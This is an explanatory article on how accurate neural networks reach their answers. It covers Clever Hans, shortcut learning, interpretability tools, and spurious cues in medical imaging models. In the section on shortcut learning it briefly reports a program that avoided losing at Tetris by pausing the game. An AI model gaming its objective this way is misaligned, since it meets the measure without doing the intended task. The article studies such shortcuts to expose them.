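# Explaining how accurate predictive models reach their answers

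## What it means to know how a model reaches its answer

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a description of a case, such as a photograph or a sentence, and outputs a guess about it. Most of the accurate ones today are neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. Explaining how such a model reaches its answers is much harder than counting how often it is right, and the research field of interpretability works on this problem. Psychologists had the same difficulty with an animal more than a century ago, and one version of the problem is still named after that case.

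### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to add, read, tell the date and recognise musical notes, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission, and a commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in September 1904 and found none. *Clever Hans*, a 1907 book by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that followed.

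Pfungst began by varying what the questioner knew. Hans had to tap the number shown on a card, and he was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the results. He was evidently getting the answers from the people present.

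That left the question of how they reached the horse. Von Osten thought that Hans could hear his unspoken inner speech, and his own trials seemed to prove it. Pfungst repeated them, and Hans still answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked. Pfungst then tried large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear, because Hans strained to look around them and it was often uncertain whether he had succeeded. Anyone who counted those doubtful trials as "unseen" would have concluded that sight did not matter.

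By watching von Osten closely, Pfungst found the cue. After posing a problem the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head gave a tiny upward jerk, and Hans stopped. Observers with stopwatches checked the order of events: over 127 measurements the horse reacted roughly 0.3 seconds after the jerk, once Pfungst had corrected for timing error. (With von Osten himself, whose movements were the faintest, the order came out clearly only in a second round.)

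Most convincingly, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. This account also explained the horse's mistakes, since Hans tapped one too many when the jerk came slightly late and one too few when it came early. Finally, Pfungst played the horse's role in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two made the telltale movements, almost always without noticing.

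Von Osten's audiences had a surface understanding of Hans. They knew which answers he gave and how often he was right, but not the steps that produced the answers. Mechanistic understanding of a model means having a step-by-step account of its internal computation that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a step or an input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, sets a similar standard. Under that standard, knowledge of the mechanism counts as understanding if people can use it to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling the network.

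By that standard, Pfungst got about halfway. He could predict what Hans would do when the input changed, but he couldn't explain what happened in the horse's brain between seeing the jerk and stopping his hoof. Pfungst could observe only inputs and outputs, which computer scientists call black-box access. Researchers who have a copy of a neural network have white-box access, which means they can also read and overwrite every value inside it.

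### Two kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a route to the right answer other than the one people intended or expected. The word covers two situations that call for opposite responses. Computer scientists call one of them the Clever Hans problem, and the philosopher Florian Boge later named the other in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024).

In the Clever Hans problem, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the answer in the available data but not elsewhere. The feature is a spurious cue if it has no real connection to the thing being predicted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag.

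In what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem, the model uses features that remain predictive on new data, but people have no concept for them and may be unable to identify them. Networks that tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina may be an example. A valid method can also be strange without involving any unknown feature, as with a small network that does clock arithmetic using waves. A spurious cue is a defect that should be removed, but an unexpected computation that is correct might be a discovery worth keeping.

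Researchers still find spurious cues in data they use every day. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined five collections of recordings, four of which are used to train programs that detect depression, Parkinson's disease or dysarthria (slurred speech caused by nerve or muscle problems) from the voice. They cut out the speech and trained classifiers on the silences. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses. On the dysarthria recordings, with one standard set of acoustic features, F1 was 0.90 for the silences and 0.82 for the full recordings. The fifth collection contains only people who stutter, so they trained the classifier to predict where each recording was made, and it reached 0.89 from silence alone.

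The evidence is uneven. The dysarthria set has only fifteen speakers, about three of whom are in the test portion, and on one of the Parkinson's sets, classification from silence was far worse than from speech (0.46 against 0.74 with features from a speech network). The gaps between words may also contain breathing related to the illness. Still, such good performance without any speech is hard to reconcile with the idea that the classifier detects illness from how people talk.

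### Why a score cannot identify the route

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The test pictures followed the same pattern. The network could therefore classify every picture correctly using either shape or position.

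| Picture | Shape rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test data: star, top right or bottom left | star (right) | star (right) |
| Test data: moon, top left or bottom right | moon (right) | moon (right) |
| New case: star, top left or bottom right | star (right) | moon (wrong) |
| New case: moon, top right or bottom left | moon (right) | star (wrong) |
| Accuracy on test data | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new cases | 100% | 0% |

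The network had learned the position rule. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between object and position, its performance fell to chance.

More testing on the old kind of picture would not have exposed this. If two rules disagree on a fraction *d* of the cases from some source, their accuracies on that source can differ by at most *d*. In the test data above, *d* is zero, so any score computed from the answers is the same for both rules. Two models can also be equally accurate without giving the same answers. For example, if two yes-or-no models are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on entirely different cases, they disagree on 20% of the cases.

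New cases help show which rule a model uses only if the possible rules give different answers on them. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out a third rule that works for the same pictures, counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. That rule would still classify every picture correctly if the objects were moved around. To detect it, a tester has to vary the size of the objects, and would have to think of the rule first to know to do that.

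The same thing happens with real models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took the language model BERT and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in random details such as the order of the examples. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) re-examined these models and reports that, despite their similar scores on the usual test, the ones that did relatively well on a related set of hard cases used the grammar of the sentences, while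 the ones that failed used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

Many studies, especially in medicine, report the AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. A model typically gives each case a score, which is higher when the condition looks more likely. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.6 and 0.2. The sick person scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

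The AUC also depends only on a model's outputs, so it is no better a guide to how the model reaches them. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to recognise emotions in recorded speech, then trained it again after adding coughs to only the "happy" clips. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943, but one cannot tell from that increase whether the classifier had become better at recognising happiness or was detecting the coughs.

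### The shortcut-learning account of 2020

By 2020 researchers had collected many separate examples of this kind, including a network that recognised cows by the grass under them and a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were one phenomenon, and their classification of decision rules is still useful. Some rules fit the training data. Some of those also work on new data from the same source, while the rest have overfitted, meaning that they suit the particular training examples and little else. Some of the rules that work on new data also keep working when the source changes, including the rule people intended. Geirhos and colleagues used "shortcut" only for rules that work on new data from the same source but fail when the source changes. This definition is narrower than the one above because it excludes strange ways of reaching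 an answer that still work after the change.

They traced shortcuts to two causes. The first is opportunity. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so collecting more photographs in the same way yields more cows on grass. The second is inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when the data leave several rules open. This bias depends on the network's layout, the training data, the measure of error and the training procedure. The star-and-moon network had separate connections for every pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it could not have taken this shortcut.

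They advised researchers to stop assuming that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy, and to check how well a model does without the information it supposedly needs. Some models still fail that check. *Chimera* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about diagrams and found that some could name the items in a diagram about as well when the diagram was missing.

One of the best-known examples in the 2020 paper has since been disputed. Geirhos and colleagues argued that standard image networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape, citing an earlier experiment in which a network shown a doctored picture of a cat with an elephant's skin labelled it "elephant". In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues objected that the doctored pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the "texture"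 also included colour and pieces of outline. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

This is probably the better experiment, but it is not conclusive, because by the paper's own measures the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal in place. The episode shows that an account of how a model reaches its answer can be standard in the field for years on the basis of one kind of test. It also shows that forcing a model to choose between two cues is a different test from removing one of them.

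### Weights that nobody wrote

It may seem odd that the makers of a program should need experiments to find out what it does. The reason lies in how training works. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next units. The weights start out random. The training program runs an example through the network, measures the error *L*, and calculates for each weight *w* how much *L* would grow if *w* rose a little. Then it moves the weight a small step the other way:

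*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the size of the step. The program repeats this a huge number of times. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the units, but not the weights. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook therefore distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training. An explanation has to describe the emergent structure, and they propose to study it as biologists study an organism, by working out which parts do what and how the parts work together.

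White-box access to a model is not enough to know how it reaches its answers. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines well. After training, the same people can inspect the network's millions of weights and every operation it performs. That description is complete in one sense, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

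Lillicrap and Kording suspected that the way a trained network reaches its answers may have no description short enough for a person to understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a summary for Go, although people have long written instruction books for it. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because it depends on a great many particular facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and children hold them) that do not follow from anything shorter. If understanding requires a short description and none exists, people can at most understand how the network learned.

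This seems a strong argument against expecting a one-page summary of an entire large network. It is a much weaker argument against explaining one behaviour at a time, because that explanation may be short even when an explanation of the whole network is not. Lillicrap and Kording themselves left open the possibility that people might one day understand a trained image network.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

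A person can understand a model without learning anything about what it predicts. For example, someone who discovers that a classifier identifies horse pictures by their copyright tags understands the classifier but has learned nothing about horses. Conversely, mathematicians had long understood clock arithmetic completely, but researchers still had to work out how a network was doing it.

AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of building blocks. In a 2020 competition, it matched experimental accuracy in about two-thirds of the cases. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said in January 2020 that the earlier version of AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly adding to anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

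Sharkey and colleagues are hopeful that researchers could learn something new about the world from a network that beats every tool people have designed for some scientific problem. They reason that such a network probably represents something people do not yet know. That inference is sound only once somebody has ruled out that the network relies on a spurious cue. Researchers also need evidence that the pattern the network uses explains the phenomenon, and philosophers call a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out general conditions under which a network would give people an explanation of something in the world, and argues that they are hard to meet whichever theory of explanation one prefers.

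### The tools

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a photograph, the result is often a heat map. Jouaiti and Ma used a method of this type on the dysarthria recordings and found that loudness ranked highest, which may reflect little more than the microphone's position. When they evened out the loudness, a classifier still reached an F1 of 0.83, with other acoustic features now ranked highest. At best, an attribution is faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove this model's output, but another model may rely on a different cue. An accurate attribution can also leave the main thing unexplained. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A heat map highlighting the label would be accurate, but it would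 not explain why the written word outweighed the apple. Researchers traced the error to units inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read one piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the model may not use it, because a probe detects correlations rather than causes.

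Interventions address that weakness. The researcher deliberately changes an input or an internal value and checks whether the output changes. Pfungst's blinders were an intervention on the input. With a network, the researcher can also change internal values, for instance by copying the activity of one unit from a run on one sentence into a run on another.

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, describe two stages in finding one. Researchers first identify features, the interpretable building blocks of the computation, and then trace how the features interact to produce the output. A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and the natural way to test it is to intervene on its parts.

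The building blocks are hard to find because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity at one point in the model as a short list of active features from a very large set, then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Researchers try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The rebuilding loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers passed the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4 through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers also dispute whether the extra network is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's ordinary units give descriptions just as sparse,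 and they trace circuits through those units directly.

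## Medical images: accurate predictions with an unknown basis

Hospitals store millions of images alongside records of each patient's age, sex, diagnoses and habits, so a research team can train a network to predict almost any entry in the record from the image. Some networks succeed at tasks that specialists thought impossible. They may rely on a biological sign that nobody had noticed, or on a trace of how the hospital took and processed the image.

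### Sex from retinal photographs

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye from the inside. Its main landmarks are the optic disc, a pale oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that branch out from the disc; and the macula, which handles detailed vision and has the fovea at its centre. Ophthalmologists routinely look at these photographs but had no way to tell a man's eye from a woman's. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs and asked which eye in each pair was a man's. They were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

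Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google had already found that a network could predict a person's sex from retinal photographs. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), they used photographs from 284,335 patients to train networks that predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The AUC for sex was 0.97 both on 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a British research study, and on 999 patients from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The two groups differed considerably in ethnicity and health, but the training photographs came from the same two sources, so the networks were not tested on data from a new source.

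Others have since obtained similar results. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93 for single photographs and 0.95 when photographs of both eyes are combined. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a model that Korot and colleagues built without writing code, which also reached an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from outside that collection. Most of the loss came from eyes with disease at the fovea, and accuracy stayed near 85% in the other eyes. If the model had relied on a cue peculiar to UK Biobank, its accuracy would probably have fallen in healthy and diseased eyes alike, so the drop is only weak evidence of such a cue.

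To find out what the networks use, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps and asked ophthalmologists to describe what 100 of the maps highlighted, without telling them which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for predictions of sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. However, the maps came from smaller, less powerful networks that the researchers trained for this purpose, not from the network that scored 0.97, and a smaller network may rely on different features.

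Ophthalmologists had many guesses, some of which Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, including the distance from disc to fovea, the thickness of the tissue behind the retina, the geometry of the vessels and traces of mascara. They trained their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time, and used it to test several ideas.

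Dieck and colleagues considered, then dropped, a genetic explanation for how the network identifies women. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a detectable patchwork among the light-sensitive cells of the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have failed to classify these women as female, but it classified 33 of 36 as female.

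They also covered parts of photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's score changed. In 120 photographs, covering the area around the disc mattered in 80% of cases and covering the centre of the macula in about half. Dieck and colleagues checked whether differences between the sexes in the size, shape or position of these landmarks could explain these results. They marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs. The measurements for men and women largely overlapped, but the angle between certain vessels leaving the disc correlated with sex.

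Dieck and colleagues evened out the colours before training, and their network still worked. But its predictions on the evened-out photographs overlapped little with those on the originals, and they take this as a sign that colour also carries information about sex. Networks seem able to reach the right answer in several ways, and which one a network uses may depend on how the photographs were prepared.

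### How much the known differences explain

Yamashita and colleagues started with features that ophthalmologists already had names for, measured them, and combined them in a simple statistical formula to predict sex. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a later paper from the same group, the formula reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. Women's photographs showed more green and blue, a more oval optic disc, and one of the main arteries running closer to the fovea. Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested about 40 measurements on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the differences may be due to chance.

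Delavari and colleagues tried to avoid that problem and to let the network suggest the features. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They made heat maps, and also had a program alter photographs until the network rated them as strongly male or strongly female. From these pictures they wrote down 14 specific hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in men".
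3. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed between the sexes.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs and corrected for multiple tests. Five held up.

Men's retinal vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points than women's. They also covered more of the upper quadrant nearest the temple. The ring of tissue around the optic disc was darker in men.

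Anyone who had skipped the last step would have reported several large sex differences that are small or absent. Statisticians often express the gap between two groups as *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For the size of the optic disc, *d* was 0.71 in the 100 photographs and 0.12 in the 400, where the difference was no longer significant. The number of branches passed, but its *d* still fell from 1.07 to 0.27.

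Delavari and colleagues did not build a classifier from the five features, but their effect sizes allow a rough estimate of how well one would do. If a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in men and women, then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The five verified values of *d* run from 0.19 to 0.30, so each feature alone gives an AUC between 0.55 and 0.58. If the features were independent, the combined *d* would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.55. The same formula converts the other AUCs into values of *d*:

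| Basis of the prediction | AUC | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Google's network | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Features chosen by ophthalmologists | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Delavari's network, on two test sets | 0.66 and 0.73 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| The five verified differences, if independent | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The five features therefore recover perhaps a fifth of the separation that the best network achieves. This is probably an overestimate, because three of the five describe the same blood vessels and overlap heavily. Counting those three as one gives an AUC of about 0.62. The features compare much better with the network that led researchers to them, which was itself weak. Ophthalmologists who learned to look for the differences picked the male eye in 66% of pairs, equivalent to an AUC of 0.66.

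These comparisons are loose, since the groups of patients differed. But other researchers also find that the known features fall short. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, a study of a Japanese island population, concedes that its measurements are insufficient, setting their 80.4% against 97% for the network. (The second figure is really an AUC and not a percentage of correct answers, so the true gap in accuracy is smaller.)

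Many small, ordinary differences could account for the missing part. About 110 independent differences with a *d* of 0.25 each would match the separation of Google's network, and fewer would be enough if a network measures each one more precisely than the software that Delavari and colleagues used. Thickness is one candidate. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner maculas even after adjustment for the length of the eye. Another team's classifier, which the review of code-free models also covers, reached an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, which record thickness directly. It is unknown whether any network picks up thickness from an ordinary photograph.

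It is also uncertain whether the networks use the five verified features. Testing fresh photographs can show that a feature differs between the sexes, but not whether a network relies on it. Delavari and colleagues argue that their network does use the features, because the hypotheses came only from pictures of what it responds to. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, mentions a dark ring around the disc in the photographs that the program had altered to look more male. This is suggestive, but the program changed the whole picture at once, and the ring may have had little to do with the rise in the score. A more direct test would be to darken only the ring in an ordinary photograph and see whether the prediction moves towards male.

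### Self-reported race from X-rays

Retinal anatomy offers some plausible explanations for predictions made from retinal images. Researchers have had less success explaining how networks predict race from medical images, although these predictions are just as accurate. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category, not a genetic one. Radiologists generally assumed that X-rays do not reveal a patient's race.

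On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.99. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still had an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98. Networks could also tell Black from White patients in X-rays of the hand (0.91) and the neck (0.92), in CT scans of the chest (up to 0.96) and, less well, in mammograms (0.81).

Gichoya and colleagues then tested one explanation after another. In some tests they tried to predict race from a suspected cue alone, without the image. In others they removed the cue, or held it constant, and checked whether the network could still predict race.

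| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Body size | Images, within groups of similar body-mass index | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Disease | Diagnosis labels alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Disease | Images with no abnormal finding | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Breast density | Density alone; density and age | 0.54; 0.61 |
| Bone density | Images with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
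| Several at once | Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

These results rule out the simplest explanations, such as a network reaching 0.97 by estimating body-mass index and nothing else. But the tests that use a cue alone are weaker than they look, because they use only the version of the cue in the patient's record. An X-ray shows where the fat and muscle are, which a single number for body-mass index can't capture. The image also contains much more information about a patient's health than a handful of diagnosis labels. In the bone test, Gichoya and colleagues clipped everything above 60% brightness but, as they acknowledge, had no way to check whether some bone remained visible.

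One of their results also fits poorly with the claim that disease plays no part. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. This does not show that disease was the cue, because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set can lower performance by itself. But it does make the case against disease less clear than the other figures suggest.

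Gichoya and colleagues also looked for the part of the image that carries the information. They divided chest X-rays into a three-by-three grid and found that hiding any one square made little difference to accuracy. Most single squares were enough to predict race almost as well as the full image. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone or from everything except the lungs, though less well than from the whole image. When the researchers covered the areas that heat maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or more.

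The researchers also could not tie the information to a particular level of detail. A low-pass filter keeps broad patches of light and dark and removes fine texture, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on images with either filter predicted race well over a wide range of filter settings. They did so even from some high-pass images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance.

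If the model can still predict race after all this, the cue must be spread across the image, or there must be many cues that can substitute for one another. Tissue could differ subtly throughout the image, but a machine setting that alters the contrast would also affect every square of the grid, so searching for the cue's location cannot separate biology from imaging procedure. Gichoya and colleagues thought procedure was an unlikely explanation because race prediction still worked when they trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location. In two of the collections, all patients also had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same process, "presumably independently of race".

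### Image settings and confounders

William Lotter questioned that presumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (2024). In two of the same public collections, Lotter found that the technical settings used to take and process the X-rays influenced the networks' race predictions, partly because of differences between racial groups in the original clinical data.

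This could happen within one hospital. Patients who can stand usually face away from the X-ray source. For patients in bed, staff often use a portable machine and take the picture from the front, which makes the heart look larger. If members of one racial group arrive as emergencies more often, the view provides some information about race, even though nobody chose it with race in mind. Care affects data throughout medicine in similar ways. For example, one well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

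Lotter's result shows that settings contribute to the race prediction, but not that they fully account for it. Earlier work had found that networks trained to detect disease missed it more often in some groups of patients. Lotter reduced this bias by correcting for the settings, without using any information about race. Gichoya and colleagues had suggested that diagnostic networks "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but their experiments could not establish this because they trained those networks to predict race. Lotter's correction supports a less direct connection, in which the same settings affect both the race prediction and the diagnosis.

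Ultrasound of the heart gives a clearer example of confounding. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on more than 400,000 heart videos from one medical centre and tested the approach on videos from another. The networks predicted sex fairly well, with an AUC of 0.85, but predicted race less well, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71. When Duffy and colleagues varied the mix of ages and sexes within each racial group in the training data, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.85. Varying the mix of races hardly changed the prediction of sex.

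The likely reason is that the network detects traits that differ between racial groups in the training data. If the Black patients are older on average than the White patients, for example, a network that can detect age from the heart will score above chance on race without detecting anything else about it. This explanation doesn't transfer directly to chest X-rays, because Gichoya and colleagues found similar performance in every age group and in both sexes. But the heart video results show that a race prediction can come almost entirely from other traits, and that a researcher can expose this by changing the training data.

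Estimates of how strong the effect is in X-rays also differ. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study by Jabbour and colleagues that reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 chest X-rays from one institution. Gichoya's team suspects that the difference comes from how Jabbour's team reused networks trained on other collections. The estimate was also very uncertain (0.54 to 0.79) because there were so few X-rays.

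None of these studies has identified a set of measurable features that together predict race from a chest X-ray with an AUC near 0.97. Image settings, body composition and disease probably each contribute, but it is still unknown how much, or whether anything else is needed.

### Beer and refried beans from knee X-rays

Predictions of sex and race could conceivably have a biological basis. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) tested two traits for which no such basis is conceivable, avoiding beer and avoiding refried beans. They trained a small standard network on knee X-rays from a large American arthritis study whose participants had also answered questions about their diet. The network predicted who avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73 and who avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63.

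A knee does not record what its owner drinks. It does carry information about other things that go with diet, and so does the X-ray machine. A made-up example shows how little is needed. Suppose that a study has two clinics of equal size, and that 60% of the patients at one avoid beans but only 30% at the other. A network that recognises the clinic from the look of its X-rays, and knows nothing else, would label everyone at the first clinic as an avoider. It would correctly label 67% of the people who avoid beans and wrongly label 36% of those who eat them. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between these two rates:

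0.5 + (0.67 − 0.36)/2 ≈ 0.65

That is already slightly more than the result for beans. Hill and colleagues traced their networks' success to several such confounding variables and found that preprocessing the images could not simply remove them.

This is a good reason not to announce that an image contains a new medical sign just because a network predicts something from it. It is weaker evidence against the retinal result, because an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a separation about three times as large as an AUC of 0.73 does, and a network trained on British volunteers also recognised sex at an outside hospital. Success on outside data is evidence against a cue that exists in only one hospital, but two hospitals may share the practice that produces the cue. For the same reason, image settings could still have explained the race predictions even though they transferred between collections.

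### Chest X-rays without the lungs

The knee study tested a prediction that should be impossible. Another check is to test a sensible prediction after hiding the part of the image that a doctor would need. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The task was to recognise five conditions: an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue, air around the lung and fluid around the lung.

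The researchers trained separate networks on each of five versions of the data. One version had the full images. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their exact outline or with a rectangle that also hid their shape and much of the heart. The other two showed only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle.

For fluid around the lung, every network reached an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 when tested on the kind of image it was trained on, even if the lungs were hidden in those images. With the rectangle blacked out, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition, and the networks did better in every case. The networks trained on full images did better when Sourget and colleagues hid the lungs than when they hid everything else.

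To check whether the masked images still contained legitimate signs of disease, Sourget and colleagues gave 75 images to a radiology resident with five years' experience. Of 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, the resident found two, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The test involved only one person and a small sample, and the resident also found the full images difficult without more information about the patient. Even so, the networks seem unlikely to have done so much better by using the signs that doctors use.

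Performance on an outside collection supports the same conclusion. The networks trained without lungs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63 there, close to guessing for most conditions. The networks trained on full images also did poorly, scoring between 0.56 and 0.72, so much of what the networks had learned from PadChest did not carry over.

The results were different for photographs of the retina, where the task was to detect glaucoma. Doctors diagnose this disease of the optic nerve mainly by comparing the optic disc with the hollow at its centre, called the cup. The dataset had only 1,345 photographs. The AUC was 0.68 for full images, 0.78 with only the disc visible, and 0.58 with the disc hidden (0.44 when it was hidden with a rectangle). Judged by this masking test, the networks relied on the region that doctors mainly use. However, an earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues, using other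 data, had detected glaucoma well without the disc.

Sourget and colleagues then took the network that was given only the disc and slightly enlarged the visible patch, but only in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0. The network evidently treated a larger patch as a sign of disease. Although the disc is the correct part of the eye to examine, its size alone does not indicate glaucoma. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that relies on it would misclassify people with naturally large or small discs.

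### Why knowing where is not knowing what

A heat map has the same limitation as masking, because it assigns importance to places and one place has many properties. For example, the heat maps for the retinal sex networks highlighted the optic disc, which led Delavari and colleagues to form hypotheses about the disc's size, its brightness, the sharpness of its edge and the darkness of the tissue around it. Any of these properties would produce much the same map. The 400 new photographs supported only the hypothesis about darker surrounding tissue.

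The same group later trained networks to tell sex from retinal images of people with diabetic eye disease (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*). They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity, and the best AUC was 0.75. The maps highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes they had highlighted the same structures in both sexes. This might mean that the disease takes a different course in women. But Delavari and colleagues note that the maps do not show which kind of damage the network detects, or whether it detects damage at all.

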